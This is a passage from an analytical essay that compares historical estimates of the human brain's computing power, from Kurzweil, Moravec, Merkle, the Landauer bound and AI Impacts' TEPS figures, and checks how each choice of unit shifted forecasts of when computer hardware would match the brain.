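If all this detail matters, each spike arriving at a synapse counts as many operations. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that capturing the complex interactions in dendrites and other parts of the neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per synaptic event, which raised his figure from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey includes estimates based on still smaller parts. Thagard (2002) put the figure at 10²³, arguing that individual protein molecules might compute, and Tuszynski (2006) put it at 10²⁸ by counting changes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁸ would delay a forecast by about 65 years at an 18-month doubling time.

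One reply is that the size of a network trained to imitate a neuron is a poor measure of how much computing the neuron does. The earlier network had millions of adjustable parameters, but Spieler and colleagues, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2024), matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 by building slowly fading memory and dendrite-like branches into their model. A better model might need even fewer.

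Another reply is that a machine can do a brain region's job without copying its neurons. Kurzweil compared this to an implant that controls insulin without simulating each cell of the pancreas. He also gave two examples from the brain:

- Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible have at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.
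- A simulation at the University of Texas needed about 10⁸ calculations per second to reproduce the function of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum. At 10⁴ per neuron, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵.

If each neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires once per second, the Texas figure works out to ten calculations each time a spike reaches a synapse, one-hundredth of Kurzweil's allowance for detailed neurons. But both examples assume that the program does everything the real region does and that the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate.

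Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. He thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He also noted that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that nothing less would do.

Language models do skilled work using units that mostly just add weighted inputs, so that work clearly doesn't require complicated neurons, although a network might make up for simpler units by having more of them or by training on more data. The detail of individual neurons matters more for copying a particular person's brain, and Kurzweil reserved his figure of 10¹⁹ for that.

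### Kurzweil's requirement and dates

Kurzweil used the figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ well before his 1999 book. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) compared it with a specialized Ricoh computer that handled 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times fewer than the brain. He argued that Moore's law doubled both the number of computing elements and the speed of each every 18 months, so the power of such machines would quadruple in that time. A personal neural computer would then match the brain in 2012. If power only doubled every 18 months, the same calculation would give 2033.

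In the 1999 book he kept the requirement but slowed the growth to one doubling a year. He started from $2,000 worth of neural-network chips that handled 2 billion connections a second in 1997. They fell seven orders of magnitude short of the requirement, and at 3.3 years per order of magnitude, they would reach it in 2020. He gave 2025 for an ordinary personal computer.

Kurzweil's requirement in *The Singularity Is Near*, 10¹⁶, is almost the same as his 1999 figure but measures something different. The 1999 figure was a count of signals at synapses. The 2005 figure was the computing needed to reproduce what each brain region does, which he estimated from examples like Watts's and then raised to be cautious. He still calculated about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second, but now multiplied them by 1,000 to get the requirement for a detailed copy.

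His projections showed personal computers reaching 10¹⁶ by 2025. He moved the date to about 2020, arguing that special-purpose chips could be a thousand times more cost-effective and that people could use idle computers on the internet. He kept the requirement and the price of about $1,000 the same, so the five-year difference came from getting more computing for the same money. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses a formula in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. For a $1,000 machine, the formula gives about 2023 for a requirement of 10¹⁶, 2017 for 10¹⁴, and about 2031 for 10¹⁹.

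This accelerating growth explains why Kurzweil wasn't worried about the complexity of neurons. In a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would add nine years to his forecast, and a billionfold error would add 26. These delays imply a tenfold improvement about every three years.

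Actual growth was slower. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes 4.4 years, so a thousandfold error shifts a forecast by 13 years and a billionfold error shifts it by 40.

Kurzweil's requirement also fell. His 2024 book uses 10¹⁴ calculations per second, according to the review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). His 1999 calculation gives the same figure if each connection carries one signal a second instead of 200. The reviewer adds that if 10¹⁴ proved too low, Kurzweil expected machines to have enough power for much more detailed simulations soon afterwards.

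Honigmann, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, writes that a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005. Multiplying by 11,200 gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ computations a second for $1,000 around 2023. That is just above the new requirement but only 1/75 of the old one, which $1,000 would not buy until about 2031 at the 16-month rate. Honigmann's current figure, 48 billion per dollar, would make both dates two years later. The comparison also favors computers, because the newest machines on Kurzweil's chart are Google chips that customers can rent but not buy.

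| Published | Requirement (per second) | Growth assumed | Date for a personal computer or $1,000 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | fourfold every 18 months | 2012 |
| 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | doubling every year | 2020, using neural-network chips |
| 2005, main text | 10¹⁶ | industry projections, plus special chips and idle computers | about 2020 |
| 2005, appendix | 10¹⁶ | a steadily rising growth rate | about 2023 |
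| 2024 | 10¹⁴ | doubling every 16 months | about 2023, calculated from the figures above |

The hundredfold cut in the requirement almost made up for the slower growth. Kurzweil's two best-known dates did not change. He first predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated that date in 2005 and 2024. He also kept 2045 as the date for what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent.

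The second date depends, in principle, on the requirement. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his Singularity as the point when the computers produced in one year have a billion times the power of all human brains. Kurzweil put the combined power of those brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second. With 10¹⁴ per brain, that total falls to 10²⁴, and the threshold should come about nine years sooner with a 16-month doubling time. AI Impacts also found it unclear why such a transformation should require a factor of a billion, since by Kurzweil's figures each year's new computers would equal all human brains in the early 2030s.

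## Instructions: scaling up from the retina

To use a count of synaptic events, a forecaster must also estimate how much computing each event is worth. Moravec avoided this by starting with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue in the eye whose job a computer program could already do. He counted the instructions the program needed to keep up with the retina, then multiplied by how much larger the whole brain is. Carlsmith, in his report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calls this the functional method. Kurzweil later made estimates the same way from models of hearing and the cerebellum.

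An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Light-sensitive cells feed several layers of other neurons, the last of which sends about a million fibres down the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

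10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The method doesn't require a theory of how neurons compute. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others, one critic objected that Moravec had ignored the microtubules inside neurons. Moravec replied that his estimate started from what the whole retina does, which reflects every mechanism that contributes to it, unless the retina produces results that nobody yet suspects. Neuroscientists have since distinguished dozens of types of cell that send signals down the optic nerve, each responding to different features of the image, so a million simple detections is probably an undercount.

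Moravec's total of 10¹⁴ instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, so it measures the computation needed to match what the brain does rather than to simulate each neuron.

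The figure of 100 instructions depends on the implementation as well as the task. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, noted that the same vision routines would need 10 to 100 times as many computers in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, as in hand-written machine code. Circuits built for the task would need far fewer. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, as he then assumed, using Lisp delays the forecast date by five to ten years.

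Converting instructions to floating-point operations changes the forecast less. Grace used a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom found across real computers to convert Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At the growth rate she used, this shifts the forecast by two years.

### Neurons, volume or weight

The method requires a second choice of unit, for measuring the size of the brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, since retinal neurons are unusually small. In *After Life*, written when the Cray 2 was the fastest commercial supercomputer, Moravec used a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10¹³ instructions per second. By 1998 he had switched to volume alone.

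Moravec gave a different account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), where he recalled getting 10¹³ by neuron count and 10¹⁴ by volume. But neuron count alone would have given him 10¹², a tenth of the figure he published.

| Basis for scaling | Retina (operations per second) | Ratio of brain to retina | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count, with Moravec's figures | 10⁹ | 1,000 | 10¹² |
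| Moravec's compromise, 1980s | 10⁹ | 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Weight, Moravec, 1999 | 10⁹ | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
| Volume, Moravec, 1998 | 10⁹ | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Neuron count, Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁰ | 100 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |

Scaling up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count delays Moravec's date by nearly 7 years if computing power doubles every year, and by 13 years if it grows a thousandfold every twenty years.

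Merkle counted "analog adds" instead of instructions. He assumed that each fibre's signal takes about 100 additions and that the retina repeats them 100 times a second, ten times as often as in Moravec's version. His estimate ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ only because his sources put the number of neurons in the brain between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². He said the result agreed well with Moravec's. Scaling by volume instead would have given 10¹⁵.

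Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computation out of each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a sensible reason to distrust a count of cells, but it doesn't show that evolution reached the same density of computation everywhere.

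Sandberg preferred neuron count and put the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's requirement might be ten to a hundred times too small, but a smaller ratio lowers the requirement, so he should have concluded that it might be too large.

Even the retina's volume is uncertain. In 1998 Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives it a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. A year later he described it as two centimetres across and counted only the 0.1 millimetres of thickness that process the image. Anatomists measure the human retina at about 11 square centimetres. If the circuitry covers that area and is 0.1 millimetres thick, the brain is about 14,000 times as large, and the requirement falls to 1.4 × 10¹³, close to Moravec's figure from the 1980s.

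### Moravec's forecasts from 1974 to 2008

Moravec recalled that his first estimate compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and came to about 10¹² operations per second. He dated his work with the retina to the mid-1980s, but the 1976 text already contains a switching estimate and an early version of the functional method.

In 1976, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions per second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as sharpening, to an image of a million points. Moravec estimated that the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one such operation. At ten images per second, human vision would therefore apply 10,000 operations to whole images every second, which would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to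 100,000 machines because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of an image. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so matching the whole brain would take a million PDP-10s, or 10¹² instructions per second.

For the switching estimate, he measured computing power by how many different states a system could move to next, expressed in bits per second. He calculated 4 × 10¹³ bits per second for the brain, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch 1,000 times a second. A PDP-10 reached at most 10⁷, so the ratio was four million, which he rounded to a million.

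This comparison favored the brain. Moravec allowed for every possible wiring of the neurons but limited the computer to its fixed set of instructions. He pointed out that if engineers could rewire the PDP-10's 100,000 components for each task, it would reach 10¹² bits per second. Forty machines, rather than four million, would then match the brain. At a tenfold improvement every five years, that choice of unit shifts the forecast by 25 years.

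In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, rejected the conclusion. He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even on machines a billion times as powerful.

The table lists Moravec's dates for hardware parity. The 1974 entry relies on his recollection, and the last two dates are each the year of publication plus the waiting time he stated.

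| Published | Requirement (instructions per second) | Growth assumed | Machine or budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | tenfold every 5 years | a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| 1976 | 10¹² | thousandfold in 10 years | $1 million | 1986 |
| 1978 | 10¹² | tenfold every 5 years | $10 million | about 1998 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | thousandfold every 20 years | $10 million | before 2010 |
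| 1988 | 10¹³ | thousandfold every 20 years | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1991 | 10¹³ | thousandfold every 20 years | not stated | before 2041 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | doubling every year | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | "the present pace" | typical personal computer | 2029 to 2039 |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | "the present pace" | typical personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

Moravec's forecast date moved twelve years later between 1976 and 1978, although the computing requirement stayed the same. In 1976 he expected cheap microprocessors to cut the price of computing a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. In 1978 he assumed steady growth instead, which adds five years, but he also raised the budget to $10 million, which takes five years off. His starting machine changed from a million small computers at $1,000 each, or $1 billion in all, to 10,000 large scientific computers at $10 million each,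 or $100 billion. That change adds ten years, and the later starting date adds the other two.

His 1978 essay also gives a forecast that doesn't depend on the brain's computing power. He noted that electronic switching, computers and "semi-intelligent" machines had arrived about thirty years apart, in 1920, 1950 and 1980. He compared these steps with stages in the brain's evolution that had each taken about 300 million years, and concluded that truly smart machines should arrive by 2010.

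Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the required 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited the 2010 date as evidence against forecasts of this kind. In 2004, Moravec remembered the second forecast as a $10,000 computer in about 2020 or 2030. At the growth rate he was using, a $10,000 computer should have reached the requirement almost seven years before a $1,000 one.

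Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, kept the estimate of 10¹³ operations a second for the brain and expected hardware to match it in less than fifty years. He estimated that desktop computers of the time performed about a million operations a second. That leaves a gap of seven orders of magnitude, which would take 47 years to close if computers improved a thousandfold every twenty years.

By 1998 the requirement had risen tenfold again, but Moravec thought growth had sped up. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the late 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the personal computer of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS. Starting from 100 MIPS, the formula gives these dates:

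| Requirement | Thousandfold every 20 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2030 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2037 | 2017 |

With the old requirement and the old growth rate, the date is 2030, the same as in 1988. The higher requirement adds three to seven years, while the faster growth removes 17 to 20. Yearly doubling pointed to 2017, but Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate", and in homes before 2030. In 2004 he remembered this forecast as about 2030.

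The assumed budget affected the forecast about as much. In the same 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain and that their successors would pass it in a decade, by about 2008. His own date was later because it was for a $1,000 machine.

Tight budgets had already held back his own field. AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets fell as fast as computing became cheaper, so their programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. An accurate forecast of computing per dollar would not have predicted how much computing power these researchers had.

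Hanson asked whether it would then be better to fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with $100,000 a year each for computing would have enough power in year 20, and ten with $10 million each would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

Between 1976 and 1998, the requirement rose a hundredfold, which adds 10 years to the forecast date at the 1970s growth rate. The budget fell a thousandfold, which adds another 15 years at the same rate.

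### The longer forecast of 1999

Grace, quoting an article dated 2009, wrote that Moravec had by then lengthened his forecast to 20 or 30 years, apparently because the cost of computing was falling more slowly. The article is actually *Rise of the Robots*, which Scientific American published in 2008 as an update of Moravec's 1999 original. The 1999 version gave 30 or 40 years. Both versions predict a robot with human intellect by 2040, so Moravec lengthened his forecast in 1999 and barely changed the date over the next nine years.

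The sentence about slowing costs also means something different in context. Moravec was describing the computers that controlled robots. Before 1990 they became cheaper but not more powerful, and after 1990 they became more powerful at a steadier price.

The longer wait seems to come from slower growth rates. In 1999 Moravec put the gap between a personal computer and the brain at a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Doubling every year would close it in 20 years. Doubling every 18 months would take 30 years and doubling every two years would take 40, which is exactly the range he gave. In 2008 he put the gap at 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. The two slower rates then give 20 and 27 years, compared with his "20 or 30".

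He was right to be cautious. In 1999 he cited a $1,600 Apple laptop that ran at more than 500 MIPS, and in 2008 a $1,099 one that ran at about 10,000. Two laptops are weak evidence of a trend, but between them performance per dollar doubled about every 22 months. He was less careful in describing the gap as millionfold. A good personal computer ran at 500 to 1,000 MIPS, so reaching 10¹⁴ instructions per second required a 100,000- to 200,000-fold increase. Using that figure would have made his 1999 dates four to seven years earlier.

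### Whether the rest of the brain works as hard

All these estimates depend on the retina being typical of the brain. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Moravec supposed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina. On the website Edge, he extended the assumption to the whole brain, writing that all its neurons seem to work about as diligently as those in the visual system.

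Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good basis for estimating the whole brain's computation, because it is a flat, highly regular structure specialised for one job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more in the same space. His own estimate, based on connections between groups of cortical neurons, was 10¹⁶ events per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought that relying on the retina could make his estimate either too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have made its computation unusually dense, or may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

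Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of progress that followed computer speed came from vision, speech, handwriting and chess. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing, and had chosen problems where they thought programs were held back by a lack of knowledge. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and knowledge. Even if he is right, the retina repeats one small calculation across an image, so its instruction count doesn't show how much computing it takes to use knowledge.

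Moravec offered computer chess as independent support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make him equal to Deep Blue in computing power at chess.

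But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's capacity were 10¹³ instructions per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about 1/3, and if it were 10¹⁶, about 1/3,000. None of these efficiencies is absurd for an organ that didn't evolve to play chess. Moravec himself estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency below 1 in 10¹⁴. With such a wide range of possible efficiencies, the chess result could fit almost any estimate of the brain's capacity.

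The estimate from chess also depends on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 320 MIPS. If Kasparov's efficiency is kept at 1/30, Moravec's argument would put the whole brain at about 10¹⁰ instructions per second, 10,000 times less than the estimate from the retina.

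Moravec's comparisons with animals are no more reliable. He observed that robots with insect-level computing power behaved like insects, getting lost when a landmark was moved, much as ants do when their trail is broken. But his ratings for animals rose between the 1999 and 2008 versions of the same article. The guppy went from about 1,000 MIPS to 10,000 and the lizard from 5,000 to 20,000, while the human brain stayed at 100 million.

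## Energy and signal traffic as units

An energy budget limits how much the brain can compute, whatever its neurons are doing. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing the brain's power in watts by the joules that each basic event costs gives the most events it can afford per second:

maximum events per second = power ÷ energy per event

The forecaster still has to choose which basic event to count. Two well-known versions of the calculation, one based on nerve impulses and the other on erased bits, use similar figures for the brain's power, but their answers differ by a factor of more than a million.

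### Merkle's budget for nerve impulses

Merkle used this method in 1989 alongside his synapse count and his retina estimate. His basic event was a nerve impulse travelling one millimetre along an axon. He argued that moving signals between gates was becoming a major limit in computers as the gates became faster and cheaper, and that the brain also has to spend energy on every signal it moves.

Many axons have a fatty coating called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and impulses jump from gap to gap. The membrane stores electric charge like a capacitor. Each passing impulse discharges it, and the cell uses energy to charge it again. Merkle put the capacitance of a small gap at 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The coated stretch between gaps is 500 times as long but has 250 times less capacitance per unit of area, so it adds 6 × 10⁻¹³. With an effective 0.11 volts across the membrane, one millimetre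 costs

½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

Ralph Merkle took the brain's power consumption to be 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because a significant part of the energy doesn't go toward useful computing.

10 ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 2 × 10¹⁵ one-millimetre steps per second

To turn these steps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. He couldn't find it in textbooks, so he estimated it from the fact that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. At one millisecond per synapse, a signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the brain would also perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second.

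This is the weakest step. It follows a single route through the brain, but an axon also has side branches, and in the cortex these form synapses only thousandths of a millimetre apart. Counting them would raise the number of synaptic operations per millimetre. But most of those branches have no myelin, so a signal uses more energy per millimetre than Merkle assumed.

Merkle considered his figure an upper bound, unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. It was slightly below his synapse count and about a hundred times his retina estimate. He concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers would take 15 years to get from the bottom of that range to the top. Using the full 25 watts would delay the date from the energy estimate by two years.

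He wrote that hardware would soon pass the brain but gave no date. He did mention the TF-1, a computer IBM was building to run at 10¹² FLOP/s and expected to have working in 1991. If one FLOP counts as one synaptic operation and computer speed doubles every 18 months from then, computers reach the bottom of his range in 1996, the energy estimate in 2007 and the top of the range in 2011.

### The Landauer bound

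In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the machine. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature (310 K) it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

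That is 3.4 million times Merkle's figure, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 years of growth with an 18-month doubling time. A factor of two comes from using 20 watts instead of 10, and the rest comes from how a neuron sends a signal. By Merkle's figures, recharging one millimetre of axon means moving about 600,000 ions across the membrane, and each ion takes on average about three times the Landauer minimum energy. The impulse carries roughly one bit, so the neuron uses nearly two million times the minimum energy to move that bit one millimetre.

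Measurements also show that neurons use far more energy per bit than the Landauer minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work on blowflies by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, who put the energy needed for one bit of visual information at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 17 million times the minimum. The article equates this to 10⁴ molecules of ATP, but a molecule of ATP supplies only about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At that rate, 10⁴ molecules would supply about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which is still more than 300,000 times the minimum.

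The bound is more useful for ruling out very high estimates. If every operation erases at least one bit, Thagard's 10²³ operations per second would take about 300 watts, and Tuszynski's 10²⁸ would take 30 megawatts, which is about what a large supercomputer uses.

Carlsmith wanted to go further and use the bound to cap the FLOP/s a machine would need. He put the idea to David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies the physics of computation. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert accepted the calculation as a rough upper bound on the bits a brain could erase, but thought that a rigorous version would require a large research project. He raised several difficulties:

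- Landauer's formula covers a simple case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. The modern version multiplies kT by the drop in entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in, and real processes waste further energy on top of that.
- The brain constantly takes in new information, and its total entropy changes little over time. The bound applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, and nobody knows how to divide the brain's activity into such steps.
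- The bits in a brain are correlated over long distances, so one can't simply add up their costs as if they were independent.
- A computer may need many extra operations to simulate something that the brain's chemistry does directly.

The last point matters most to a forecaster, because the bound applies to the brain, while R applies to the machine. To reproduce what a brain does by erasing 10²¹ bits a second, a digital computer might need more than 10²¹ operations a second, or far fewer. Wolpert expected the bound to be a large overestimate of the brain's computation, since neurons use elaborate machinery to send one bit. He pointed out that biology can be more efficient than this, since ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the bound, while silicon computers are seven or eight orders away.

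Some engineers hope to avoid the bound through reversible computing, which keeps enough information to undo every step and so erases nothing. Wolpert doubted that this helps, because a machine has to clear the stored information before its next use. Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the bound, partly because other methods gave lower numbers, but he didn't consider this method conclusive.

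*Brain Efficiency*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Landauer's minimum applies only to a bit that is wrong half the time or takes forever to switch. A reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much energy. The essay also treats a wire as a chain of devices about a nanometre long, each of which uses that energy again to pass the bit on. Sending a bit one millimetre then takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is more than Merkle's 5 femtojoules for a nerve impulse. By this standard the brain has almost no room for improvement, although by Landauer's it uses a million times the minimum energy.

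A signal in a metal wire doesn't hop from one electron to the next, so no law of physics requires a minimum amount of energy for each nanometre it travels. The essay's formula fits the wires in today's chips well, so it is reasonable evidence about current engineering but weak evidence about what is possible. The disagreement affects what happens after hardware parity more than the date of parity. The essay estimates that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, computers could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. If the brain is already near those limits, equally efficient machines would arrive only as progress in conventional chips runs out.

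### How little of the 20 watts goes to computing

All these calculations divide up the power of the whole brain. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert tried to separate out the part used for computation. They counted combining inputs inside a neuron as computation, and sending spikes and releasing neurotransmitter as communication. In the cortex, computation used 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts. The rest of the brain's usual 20 watts runs other parts of the brain, keeps cells alive, or turns into heat as cells make ATP from glucose.

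Using 0.1 watts lowers the Landauer bound 200-fold, to about 3 × 10¹⁹ erasures per second. With an 18-month doubling time, that would make a date based on the bound more than 11 years earlier. Merkle counted the movement of signals, so the 3.5 watts is the right figure for his method. It gives 7 × 10¹⁴ steps per second, about a third of his estimate, and makes the date just over two years earlier. Both results cover only the cortex.

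Levy and Calvert also found that neurons compute about 10⁸ times less efficiently than physics allows. By contrast, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) puts the brain's efficiency at up to 79% of the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on a proposed arrangement of neurons in spheres. For a 20-watt brain, the two figures are consistent only if each FLOP erases about 850 bits. Their efficiency estimate therefore depends on how much computation they assume the brain does, which they didn't measure.

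Computers spend most of their energy on communication too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a graphics processor running a network as large as the brain's would use 300 kilowatts to move data. This assumes that it reads 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths a hundred times a second from memory chips three centimetres away. The brain stores each strength at the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel.

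### Traversed edges per second

*Brain performance in TEPS*, a 2015 estimate by AI Impacts, uses communication as the unit. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the score on a supercomputer benchmark called Graph 500. The computer builds a large random network of points joined by links, or edges, then starts at one point and follows the links outward until it has reached every point it can. This takes almost no arithmetic, but the computer must keep fetching data from unpredictable places in its memory.

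To measure the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge. It assumed 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The same multiplication gives the number of synaptic operations per second. An advantage of TEPS is that nobody has to decide how much arithmetic a spike is equivalent to.

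Switching from FLOP/s to traversed edges per second (TEPS) lowers the score of Sequoia, then the fastest computer on Graph 500, about 700-fold. Sequoia ran at about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on Linpack but reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just inside the bottom of the brain's range. A forecaster who counted one FLOP per synaptic operation would have kept the same range for the brain and concluded that Sequoia was already 27 to 950 times as powerful. At the growth rate AI Impacts assumed, tenfold every four years, a 700-fold drop delays the forecast date by more than 11 years.

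The comparison treats following a link as equivalent to a spike and ignores communication inside neurons. The benchmark's networks had up to 2 × 10¹² points with about 32 links each, while the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with several thousand links each. AI Impacts expected the total number of links to matter more than their arrangement, and thought random links were probably harder for a computer than the brain's more local ones. Carlsmith called communication estimates promising but did not vet them.

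AI Impacts then calculated that matching a brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, based on a supercomputer price of about $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS. The hourly cost of matching a brain would have to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700 to reach $100, which would take about seven to thirteen years if prices fell tenfold every four years. The page's summary gives a range of seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029.

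Computer speed has since reached the brain's range. In June 2025 Japan's Fugaku led the Graph500 list with 2.04 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. That November, NVIDIA took first place with 4.1 × 10¹⁴, using 8,192 of its H100 processors in a commercial data centre in Dallas. But the test network had 35 trillion links, a fifth to a ninth of the number of synapses in AI Impacts' estimate. The record had risen about 17-fold in 11 years. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes nearly nine years.

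The price of TEPS has fallen much less than AI Impacts expected. H100s rented for roughly $2 to $6 an hour in 2025. At those prices, the Dallas run cost $16,000 to $49,000 an hour, or 4 to 12 cents an hour for each billion TEPS. That is two to seven times cheaper than in 2015, but the trend AI Impacts assumed would have made it about 500 times cheaper. Matching the brain would cost about $700 to $77,000 an hour. Record attempts are designed for speed rather than low cost, so a smaller cluster might be cheaper per TEPS.

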